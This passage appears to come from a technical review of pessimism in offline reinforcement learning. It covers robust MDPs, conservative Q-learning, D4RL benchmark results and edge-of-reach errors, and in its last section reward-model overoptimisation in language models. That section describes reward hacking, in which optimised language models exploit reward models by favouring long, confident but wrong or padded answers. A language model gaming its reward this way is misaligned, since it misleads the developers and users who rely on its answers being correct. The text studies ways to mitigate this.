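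A small problem from Grand-Clément's notes shows why. One action leads to a good state with probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and otherwise to a bad state. The other action swaps these probabilities. The reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, and both states lead back to the start. If the policy always takes the same action, the opponent can choose p so that the system never reaches the good state, and the policy is worth 0. A policy that picks an action by a fair coin toss reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. With γ = 0.9, it is worth 2.4. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the opponent could make both actions lead to the bad state, and randomising would not help.

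Randomised policies are harder to use. Grand-Clément points out that in healthcare, for example, it could be difficult to explain to practitioners why a random number should influence a treatment.

Linking actions within a state doesn't help with the fixed-bias coin, because its two bets occur at different steps. Some researchers allow links across states, for instance by limiting how many times the probabilities can deviate along a path, or by making them all depend on a few common factors. In *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*, Achab and Neu (2021) split each state into a worst-case and a best-case version, which produces a robust problem outside the usual types of rectangularity. But these alternatives need special structure. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that (s, a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets are essentially the only ones for which backward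 planning works with every possible reward.

### Faster algorithms for rectangular sets

Algorithms for solving rectangular problems have become much faster. Ho and colleagues reduce each update for a broad class of s-rectangular sets to a small number of simpler problems. Their algorithms ran several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and were often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

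Other recent work aims to prove that policy iteration, which alternates between finding the worst-case value of the current policy and improving the policy, is strongly polynomial. This means that the number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, however large or precise its numbers are. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* for (s, a)-rectangular sets that limit the largest change in any one probability, with a fixed discount factor. In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi (2026) extends the result to sets that limit the sum of the changes, and shows that even evaluating a policy is hard with some other measures of distance.

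In *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) extend the result to general interval sets and Wasserstein sets. For a fixed discount factor, they also show how to write a robust problem as a single linear programme of manageable size if linear inequalities define its sets. These advances reduce the time needed to find a robust policy without making the policy less cautious.

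### Consistency and rectangular beliefs

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave a different argument for rectangularity. They considered someone who ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions and updates every distribution by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. They showed that this person's later choices always agree with the original plan if the set is rectangular. In their setting, a set is rectangular if it includes every combination of one distribution's probabilities for the next step with another's probabilities for what follows.

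Otherwise, a player can plan one action and later prefer another, as the coin with a fixed bias shows. Suppose that after the first toss the player may exchange the second bet for a certain 0.4. Before the first toss, keeping both bets has a worst case of 1, while planning to exchange has a worst case of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the player plans to keep the second bet. After the first toss, both biases remain possible and the second bet has a worst case of 0.2, so the player now prefers the certain 0.4.

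Making the set rectangular removes this reversal by adding models in which the bias changes between tosses, even though the player knows it stays the same. The worst case is then 0.4 for keeping both bets and 0.6 for exchanging, so the player plans to exchange from the start.

The player could instead keep the original set and plan, as with static CVaR. To do so without working through the whole plan again, the player must remember how likely the first result was under each bias, and what the plan would have earned under each bias if the toss had gone the other way. In infra-Bayesian theory, the offsets hold the second of these.

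## Whether penalties stop policies from exploiting learned models in control tasks

The guarantees for pessimism require an error bound that nobody can compute for a large neural network, so researchers have to test by experiment whether penalties work in such systems. Most of these experiments use simulated robots. The system learns a policy offline, but researchers can then run that policy in the simulator and compare its actual return with the predicted value.

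### The robots and their records

D4RL's most widely used tasks feature a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah, which also runs on two legs. The hopper's reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small amount for effort. Hopper and walker episodes last up to 1,000 steps and end early if the robot falls. Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps.

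For each robot, D4RL provides records from policies of different quality. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Mixed" data record everything a policy tried while learning, and "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert records. A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert about 100. NeoRL, the other benchmark on which Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY, has similar robots, but its designers wanted records closer to those of real applications.

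### Values in the billions

Most methods for these tasks train a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the value of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The standard update moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the current policy would take in the next state. The records often contain no trial of that action, so the update relies on a guess. Training then shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest guesses.

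Without a penalty, value estimates can be far too high. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an unpenalised system with a learned world model on the walker's medium-expert data. Its rewards averaged about 4 per step, which gives a discounted total of about 400 if continued forever with γ = 0.99. The estimated values exceeded 10 billion, and the policy performed poorly.

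Without a penalty for unrecorded actions, a policy can fail even when it is trained on expert data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no such penalty, scored between −1.9 and 0.7 on three robots when trained on expert data. A policy that copied the recorded actions scored at least 107.

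### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the usual training objective. The system chooses the Q-function that minimises

α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · (average squared error in the Bellman update)

The first part lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. The version that Kumar and colleagues tested most replaces the policy's average value with a soft maximum over all actions, ln Σ exp Q(s, a), so the penalty mainly lowers the highest values.

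If the system can store a separate value for every state and action, the basic objective has a simple solution:

Q(s, a) = Bellman target − α · [ π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1 ]

Here β(a | s) is the share of the records in state s that contain action a. Suppose an action makes up 10% of the records but the policy takes it 90% of the time. The ratio is 9, so the action's estimated value drops by 8α. The other action makes up 90% of the records and the policy takes it 10% of the time, so its estimated value rises by 0.89α. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimated value drops by 7.1α at each update. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's average estimated value is a lower bound on its true value, though some individual actions may still have inflated values.

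CQL also provably maximises the return estimated from the records minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. For a fixed penalty weight α, this penalty depends on the proportions of the recorded actions, not on the number of records. An action that makes up 10% of the records receives the same penalty after ten records as after a million, whereas a lower confidence bound would subtract almost nothing after a million. The theory does permit a smaller α as data accumulate.

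Early results were strong. CQL was nearly a controlled test of the penalty, since it added about 20 lines of code to SAC and changed little else. Averaged over the 18 walking and running datasets in the 2020 paper, SAC scored 6, copying 37 and CQL 72. (The SAC and copying averages are approximate because the table repeats baseline scores for two of the walker's datasets, apparently by mistake.) On harder tasks, some gains were large as ratios but small in absolute terms. With human demonstrations of a robotic hand using a hammer, CQL scored 4.4 and copying 1.5.

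### Penalising disagreement

Other methods penalise actions on which several learned models disagree. SAC-N, which Gaon An and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains N Q-functions and uses the lowest of their estimates in every update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · min over i of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

Taking the lowest of several noisy estimates reverses the optimizer's curse, because the result is usually too low. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average underestimate grows slowly as Q-functions are added, from 1.54 standard deviations with ten to about 3.0 with 500. EDAC, from the same paper, therefore adds a term that makes the Q-functions differ more on actions missing from the data, so that a smaller ensemble can be pessimistic enough.

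MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, apply the penalty to learned world models instead. MOPO trains an ensemble of models and subtracts λ · u(s, a) from each simulated reward, where u is the largest spread that any model predicts for the outcome. This spread is an estimate of the noise in the outcome, so it measures disagreement between the models only indirectly. MOReL measures the largest gap between any two models' predictions and ends the simulated episode with a large negative reward if the gap exceeds a threshold.

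Sims and colleagues list scores on twelve D4RL datasets for all of these methods except SAC-N and MOReL, and for MOBILE (2023), which penalises differences between the values that several world models imply. The averages are as follows.

| Method | Target of the penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the records | none | 36.5 |
| CQL | departures from recorded actions | 61.6 |
| MOPO | spread predicted by world models | 70.3 |
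| EDAC | disagreement among Q-functions | 76.0 |
| MOBILE | disagreement about values among world models | 80.0 |

Some of CQL's original lead came from a weak baseline. Behavior cloning on the walker's medium data scores 70.9 in this list, compared with 6.6 in the 2020 paper, probably because D4RL revised its datasets in between.

Penalties were still competitive in 2026, when the best conservative methods had higher average scores than NEUBAY. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to make CQL less pessimistic by replacing its one-step update with one that uses recorded rewards over several steps. This draws the estimates towards the value of the recorded behaviour, and they report that it scores consistently higher on D4RL than earlier one-step methods. But each of these comparisons comes from a paper that proposes its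 own method, so none is independent.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A high score doesn't show that a penalty helped an agent pursue its rewards safely, because the agent may score well almost regardless of the rewards used in training. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, and many performed well anyway.

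In the clearest case, the hopper, the policy that produced the medium data stayed upright for 457 steps on average. Policies trained with ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm, stayed upright for 808 steps with the true rewards and 998 with reversed rewards, which penalise the hopper for staying up and moving forward.

Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call a survival instinct. A pessimistic method assigns low values to anything outside the records, so the policy learns to stay within them for as long as possible. If every recorded step has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, staying within the records forever is worth −100. The settings for ATAC let values fall to −200 in this case, so leaving the records can be valued lower than staying and receiving −1 at every step. Since the researchers removed the steps on which the hopper fell, it can stay within the records only by staying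 upright.

The same happens in a small grid where an agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration learned to reach the key from each of the three wrong reward signals, but copying the recorded behavior failed.

Li and colleagues prove that pessimism and favourable data together produce the effect, and their results for CQL show how much it varies. The scores for copying below come from Sims and colleagues.

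| Dataset | Copying | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 54.1 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, mixed | 16.6 | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 43.2 | 57.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 44.0 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Walker, medium | 70.9 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

The hopper's mixed data include many kinds of behaviour, so an agent can stay within the data without moving well, and CQL needs the true rewards to learn to move well. On the half-cheetah's medium data, where no episode ends early, training with wrong rewards gives about the same score as copying the recorded behaviour, and the true rewards add 14 points.

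The walker's low scores may be due to unstable training rather than the wrong rewards, because removing the steps on which it fell reduced CQL's score to 2.1 even with the true rewards.

Results were similar on robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Averaged over 15 tasks, CQL succeeded 48% of the time with the true rewards and 42% to 43% with each kind of wrong reward. Most of that gap comes from one task, opening a door. The records again contain a hint, because Li and colleagues changed the environment so that episodes end on success instead of always lasting 500 steps.

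The way the researchers chose settings weakens these results. For each dataset and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings and kept the one that did best in the simulator. The true rewards therefore influenced the choice, even for agents that never saw them in training.

If staying within the records produces good behaviour, removing the dangerous records should make a policy safer. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks in which robots had to avoid hazards. They deleted every unsafe step and ran ATAC unchanged. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised safety method for each task did so on seven. But on the four tasks that involved driving in a circle, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of 2.8 to 6, so safe records did not guarantee a safe policy. Li and colleagues also warn that if records are biased the wrong way, correct rewards may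 fail to produce the intended behaviour.

### Values that nothing corrects

Sims and colleagues challenge a different part of the usual explanation that world-model penalties work by stopping the policy from exploiting the model's errors. If that explanation were true, a perfect model would need no penalty.

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator and kept the rest of the procedure. This makes the penalties for model uncertainty zero, so MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE become the same algorithm. RAVL, their proposed method, has no penalty on the world model and instead uses the lowest value from several Q-functions, as EDAC does. The scores on nine datasets were as follows.

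| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Same method, true model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
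| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model, the hopper and walker mostly failed, but the half-cheetah did not. Sims and colleagues attribute the failures to the short simulations that these methods use to limit model error. Suppose a robot can move one metre per step, the records cover positions up to 10 metres, and each simulation lasts five steps. The robot can reach 15 metres only on the last step, so it never tries an action there. The simulations therefore never correct the value at 15 metres, but the update for the previous position still uses it. If that value is 1,000 too high and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the error adds 0.99⁵ × 1,000 = 951 to the value at 10 metres. The policy then heads for 15 metres because of the inflated value. Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states.

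They tested this explanation in a two-dimensional world with known dynamics, where simulations lasted 10 steps and full episodes lasted 30. The estimated values grew without limit, and the policy ignored the real rewards. Correcting the values only at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states during training, solved the problem.

The rewards in the robot tasks also fit this account. The learned model predicted a reward of 3.96 per step for the walker, the same as the simulator, and slightly less than the simulator for the other two robots. It would have had to predict about 100 million per step for false rewards to raise the estimated values to 10 billion. NEUBAY's results are also consistent with this account, since cutting its simulations short caused severe overestimation.

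This evidence concerns accurate models and short simulations. Sims and colleagues accept that errors in the world model could also matter in other environments, and suggest combining the two kinds of penalty. RAVL is itself pessimistic, so its success supports applying the penalty to values, where the errors arise in these experiments, rather than removing it.

### How well disagreement tracks error

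Disagreement is a useful warning only if it is high where predictions are wrong. Ni and colleagues report that disagreement among world models correlates with prediction error. In Sims and colleagues' two-dimensional world, the Q-functions disagreed much more at the edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, as intended.

Sims and colleagues found that MOPO's penalty is only partly correlated with the variance among RAVL's Q-functions, with correlations of 0.49 for the hopper, 0.43 for the walker and 0.27 for the half-cheetah. Squaring these figures shows that one signal accounts for 7% to 24% of the variation in the other. This overlap may be enough for MOPO's penalty to discourage edge-of-reach states by accident. But neither signal is the actual error, so the correlations do not show how accurate either one is.

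Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that offline learning needs more precise uncertainty estimates than existing techniques could provide. EDAC's later scores suggest that rough estimates can be enough on these benchmarks, at least after tuning for each dataset.

Some methods use a very rough estimate of uncertainty. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) measures it as half the gap between two Q-functions. The method shifts each action slightly to raise a score, the average of the two Q-functions minus this uncertainty, and the paper reports that this improves two existing methods on D4RL. If both Q-functions are 100 too high, however, the gap is zero and the method does not detect the error. The convergence proof also assumes that the shifted action is always less uncertain than the original. Maximising the score does not ensure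 this, because a high enough average can outweigh greater uncertainty.

### What the penalty contributes

Some form of pessimism prevents runaway value estimates. CQL differs from SAC by little more than its penalty, but on expert data CQL matches the expert while SAC barely moves. RAVL's results show that pessimism helps even when the world model is perfect.

Much of the good behaviour, however, comes from the training data. On the half-cheetah's medium data, CQL scores 43 with uninformative rewards and 57 with the true ones, because the penalty keeps the policy near behaviour that was already fairly good. The benchmark's hopper data helps further because its recordings end when the hopper falls, so a policy that stays close to the data also stays upright.

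CQL's penalty made little difference on random data, which offer no good behaviour to copy. On the three random datasets in the 2020 paper, SAC averaged 15 and CQL 18. This is probably because random behaviour tries many different actions, so the data correct more of the overestimates. The penalty therefore seems to matter most when the data cover a narrow range of actions, where it protects the policy mainly by keeping it close to what the previous operator did. If that operator was poor, the penalty is likely to help much less than the D4RL averages suggest.

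## Whether penalties stop language models from exploiting reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem, with human approval in place of a simulator's reward. People cannot judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers have them compare a limited number of answers, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. A search for answers with high predicted scores can then find answers that the reward model overrates.

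### Reward models and two ways of optimising them

To collect the data, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r̂, and its predicted chance that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is

1 / ( 1 + exp( r̂(y′) − r̂(y) ) )

Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The recorded choices are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical rate of agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%.

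Developers can then train the language model on the scores. The model before this training is the base policy, π_ref, and the trained policy π should maximise

average r̂ under π − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the base policy, so a larger β keeps π closer. The exact solution multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Developers approximate this solution with a policy gradient algorithm, usually PPO.

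Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It draws N answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the base policy is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.2 for 512 answers and 8.4 for 12,500, so each further increase in divergence requires many more samples than the last.

### Why quality rises and then falls

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising against a reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. As they optimised against a proxy, its score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the change in the gold score was roughly d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and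 falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

A small example shows how such a fall can happen. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 0 to the 80% of a base policy's answers that are wrong in ordinary ways, 1 to the 19.9% that are correct, and 2 to the 0.1% that are long, confident and wrong. Best-of-N returns a correct answer when the sample includes at least one correct answer and no overrated ones. The probability of this is 0.999^N − 0.8^N.

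| Answers sampled, N | 1 | 4 | 24 | 100 | 512 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the returned answer | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.99 |
| Chance that it is correct | 19.9% | 58.6% | 97.2% | 90.5% | 59.9% | 0.7% |

Sampling more answers helps at first, because a correct one is more likely to be among them. Beyond about 24 samples, it mainly makes overrated answers more likely to appear. The average score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score would not notice the decline in accuracy.

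### Ensembles and the errors their members share

Coste and colleagues tested whether combining several reward models stops a language model from exploiting them. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the order of the data and the random starting weights of the final layer. They combined the scores in three ways, using the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues relate these three rules to the entropic formula. How well the rules work depends on whether the reward models make the same mistakes. In the following example, λ is 0.5.

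| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Overrated by one model | 5 | 12, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Overrated by all five | 2 | 8.0, 8.1, 7.9, 8.2, 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

Both cautious rules reject an answer that only one model overrates, while the mean still ranks it above the sound answer. No rule rejects the answer that all five models overrate, because they give it similar scores.

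The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies in the main comparison had 44 million, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. To imitate disagreement between people, Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the training choices reversed. With best-of-N, they sampled up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average result of a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy data. The gold score did not decline under either cautious rule, but it did under the mean when the data were noisy.

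PPO was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. The variance penalty may have helped by limiting disagreement among the reward models. With noisy data, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

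This test could not reveal errors that the proxies shared with the gold model, because it treated the gold model's score as true quality. The proxies learned from the gold model's choices, so they could also learn its errors. If the gold model scored padded answers too highly and the proxies learned to do the same, padding would count as an improvement.

In the 2023 paper *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because some errors appeared in every member. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because models with the same pretraining share more errors. Separate pretraining is far more expensive, however, and still left some reward hacking.

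### How far a reward model can be trusted

A single reward model gives no disagreement to measure, but its average error still limits how much harm a policy can do by exploiting it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this case. They write ε² for the reward model's average squared error on the base policy's answers. They also define a coverage coefficient for each policy π:

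C(π) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of π(y)/π_ref(y)

The coefficient is 1 for the base policy itself. It is 25 for a policy that gives only the best 4% of the base policy's answers, in their original proportions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ √( C(π) · ε² )

Subtracting the right-hand side from a policy's average score therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's true quality. The bound becomes less useful as the policy concentrates on answers that the base policy rarely gives.

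The same quantity also limits what any method can achieve. Huang and colleagues prove that for any coefficient C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there are cases in which a method falls short of some policy with that coefficient or a lower one by at least

¼ · √( C · ε² )

This limit holds however many answers the method samples, because a small average error can be concentrated on the answers that matter. If good answers make up 4% of the base policy's output, the reward model can have a root-mean-square error of 0.1 overall and still be off by 0.5 on every good answer. The formula then gives an unavoidable loss of 0.125. More computation at the time of answering cannot replace a better reward model or a base policy that gives good answers more often.

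Best-of-N often loses more than this. It can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, so its coverage coefficient is at most N, and the reward model's errors can cause a loss of about √(N · ε²). A larger N increases this potential loss but reduces the loss from samples that contain no good answer. On the hardest problems, even the best N leaves a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for all methods is proportional to ε. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore reduce best-of-N's loss on these problems by a factor of only about 100. The best N also varies between prompts, and developers usually cannot tell when they have exceeded it.

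Best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit if the policy it is compared with never makes any answer much more likely than the base policy does. The question with the overrated answers meets this condition because a policy that always answers correctly needs to make each correct answer only about five times as likely as the base policy does. With 24 samples, best-of-N gives a correct answer 97% of the time.

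### Pessimism by rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses separate settings for the amount of computation and the degree of caution. It aims to sample from the policy that maximises

average r̂ under π − β · ½ · ( C(π) − 1 )

The term ½(C(π) − 1) is the chi-squared divergence between π and the base policy. Since C(π) determines how large the average error can be, the penalty grows with the uncertainty about the policy's true quality. The solution multiplies each answer's base probability by

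max( 0, (r̂ − λ)/β )

where λ is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the example with the overrated answers, β = 0.1 gives λ = 0.505. The multiplier is 0 for ordinary wrong answers, 4.95 for correct ones and 14.95 for overrated ones. The policy is correct 98.5% of the time and gives an overrated answer the other 1.5% of the time. With a KL penalty of the same weight, the multipliers grow exponentially with the score, and 99% of the answers are overrated. With the best weight for the KL penalty, about 0.3, the policy is correct only 78% of the time.

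The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and choose λ so that their multipliers average 1.
2. Go through a new set of N answers in turn, and accept each with a probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest multiplier possible.
3. Return the first accepted answer, or one more draw from the base policy if there was none.

In the example, the algorithm accepts every overrated answer it reaches, a third of the correct answers and no ordinary wrong answers. Overall, it accepts about one answer in 15. Answers after the accepted one have no effect, so once N is large enough for an acceptance, increasing it further does not make an overrated answer more likely. Sampling a KL-regularised policy in the same way can require exponentially more answers as β falls.

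With the right β, the loss is at most of the order of √(C · ε²), and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For any fixed β, the guarantee continues to hold as N grows, so quality can fall, but not below the guaranteed level. The right β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown, so developers have to tune it.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with four reward models on questions with known answers. The figures below show the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base policy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For these figures, the base policy was Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and the budget was 8,192 answers per question.

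| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

The difference is clear only for the smallest reward model, where best-of-N's accuracy fell below the base policy's and the pessimistic method's stayed close to it. On two other question sets, MMLU and MATH, the pessimistic method had the higher average in six of eight comparisons, but the margins of error always overlapped. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because each answer was simply right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-N does well. The comparison also used the best β for the pessimistic method but a fixed N for best-of-N, so it is stronger evidence that the pessimistic method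 is robust to a large N than that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

### When rare errors are very large

KL penalties are least effective when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that, in this case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, but barely improve on its true quality.

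Suppose a policy takes all the answers that score t or more purely by mistake and raises their total probability to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average score. If the tail is light, and the base policy gives such answers with probability exp(−t), the KL divergence from the base policy stays close to 10 however large t is. If the tail is heavy, and that probability is 1/t³, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

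| Score t | New probability | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 | 0.0024 | 5,000,000 |

A policy can behave almost always like the base policy and still get most of its score from extremely rare answers. A KL penalty hardly discourages this strategy, while the chi-squared penalty penalizes it heavily. But the chi-squared penalty can also fail if the reward model's errors are so heavy-tailed that the average squared error is infinite, because Huang and colleagues' bounds then give no guarantee.

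Kwa and colleagues show that optimising the score with a weak enough KL penalty does improve true quality if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. They looked for heavy tails in open reward models and found results consistent with light ones, so their theorem is more a warning about possible future rewards than an explanation of the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Capping the score would also rule out the extreme case, but it would not prevent milder exploitation, since no score in the example with the overrated answers is above 2.

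Strong regularisation before the reward model is used might even make reward hacking worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model directly on an AI judge's preferences between answers, using three strengths of penalty for moving away from the base policy. They then optimised each version against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of cumulative reward hacking rose with the penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146. The evidence is weak, because it comes from a workshop paper with only three settings. The researchers attribute the rise to stronger penalties making answers less varied, but the entropy of the three policies, which measures this variety, was almost the same, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the appendix also shows that entropy rises with the penalty, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support.

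### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A chi-squared penalty limits how far the whole policy moves, even when the reward model is right about the answers it moves towards. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and penalise individual answers instead. Their method, caution, reverses an exploration technique in which a system seeks out situations it predicts poorly.

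The method trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features, which are the outputs of one of its middle layers. The training data are ordinary answers from the base policy, and nobody has to label them. For a new answer y, the score is

r̂(y) − λ · ‖ predicted features − actual features ‖²

The prediction error should be small for answers like those in the training data and large for unusual ones. It therefore acts like the margin in a lower confidence bound, although nobody has shown that it is at least as large as the reward model's actual error.

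Yu and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed. If the two have the same spread, the answer that best-of-N selects has on average 71% of the quality of the best answer in the sample, whatever N is. With a suitable penalty, this percentage approaches 100% as N grows. But best-of-N also keeps improving with N without the penalty in this case, so the analysis doesn't explain the fall in quality that the penalty is meant to prevent.

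Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base policy and OASST DeBERTa as the reward model, a different OASST model from the one Huang and colleagues tested. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training questions, then tested the method on new GSM8K questions, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. In the table, "best" is the highest accuracy at any N from 1 to 512.

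| Questions | Selection by | Best accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | penalty | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| | both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | penalty | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| | both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | penalty | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| | both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. The method worked best when the penalty had 60% to 80% of the total weight. The choice of features mattered too. When the predictor learned to reproduce the outputs of a random network instead, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

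A larger predictor reproduced the features with about half the error of a lightweight one, but accuracy at N = 512 was lower, at 80.2% instead of 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can become so accurate that it also reproduces the features of unusual answers, which then receive little penalty. Developers therefore cannot judge the penalty by how well the predictor fits its training data.

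In one of their examples, a question about three people's laundry, the correct answer is 100 pounds. The reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was a long, orderly solution that arrived at 50 and ignored the required format for the final answer. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. Yu and colleagues suggest that the answer stood out because it broke the formatting rule; the penalty did not check the arithmetic. They also note that on easier problems the penalty helps by removing badly formatted answers, many of which contain the right number. Part of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from better formatting, which a simple format check could also achieve.

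On BigBench-Hard, when the reward model chose from 512 answers, over 98% of its choices were wrong. Accuracy was a tenth of the best it reached with fewer answers to choose from, and the highest scores had become a sign that an answer was wrong. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model altogether raised it to 22.1%. The same pattern appeared on MATH-500, with smaller differences.

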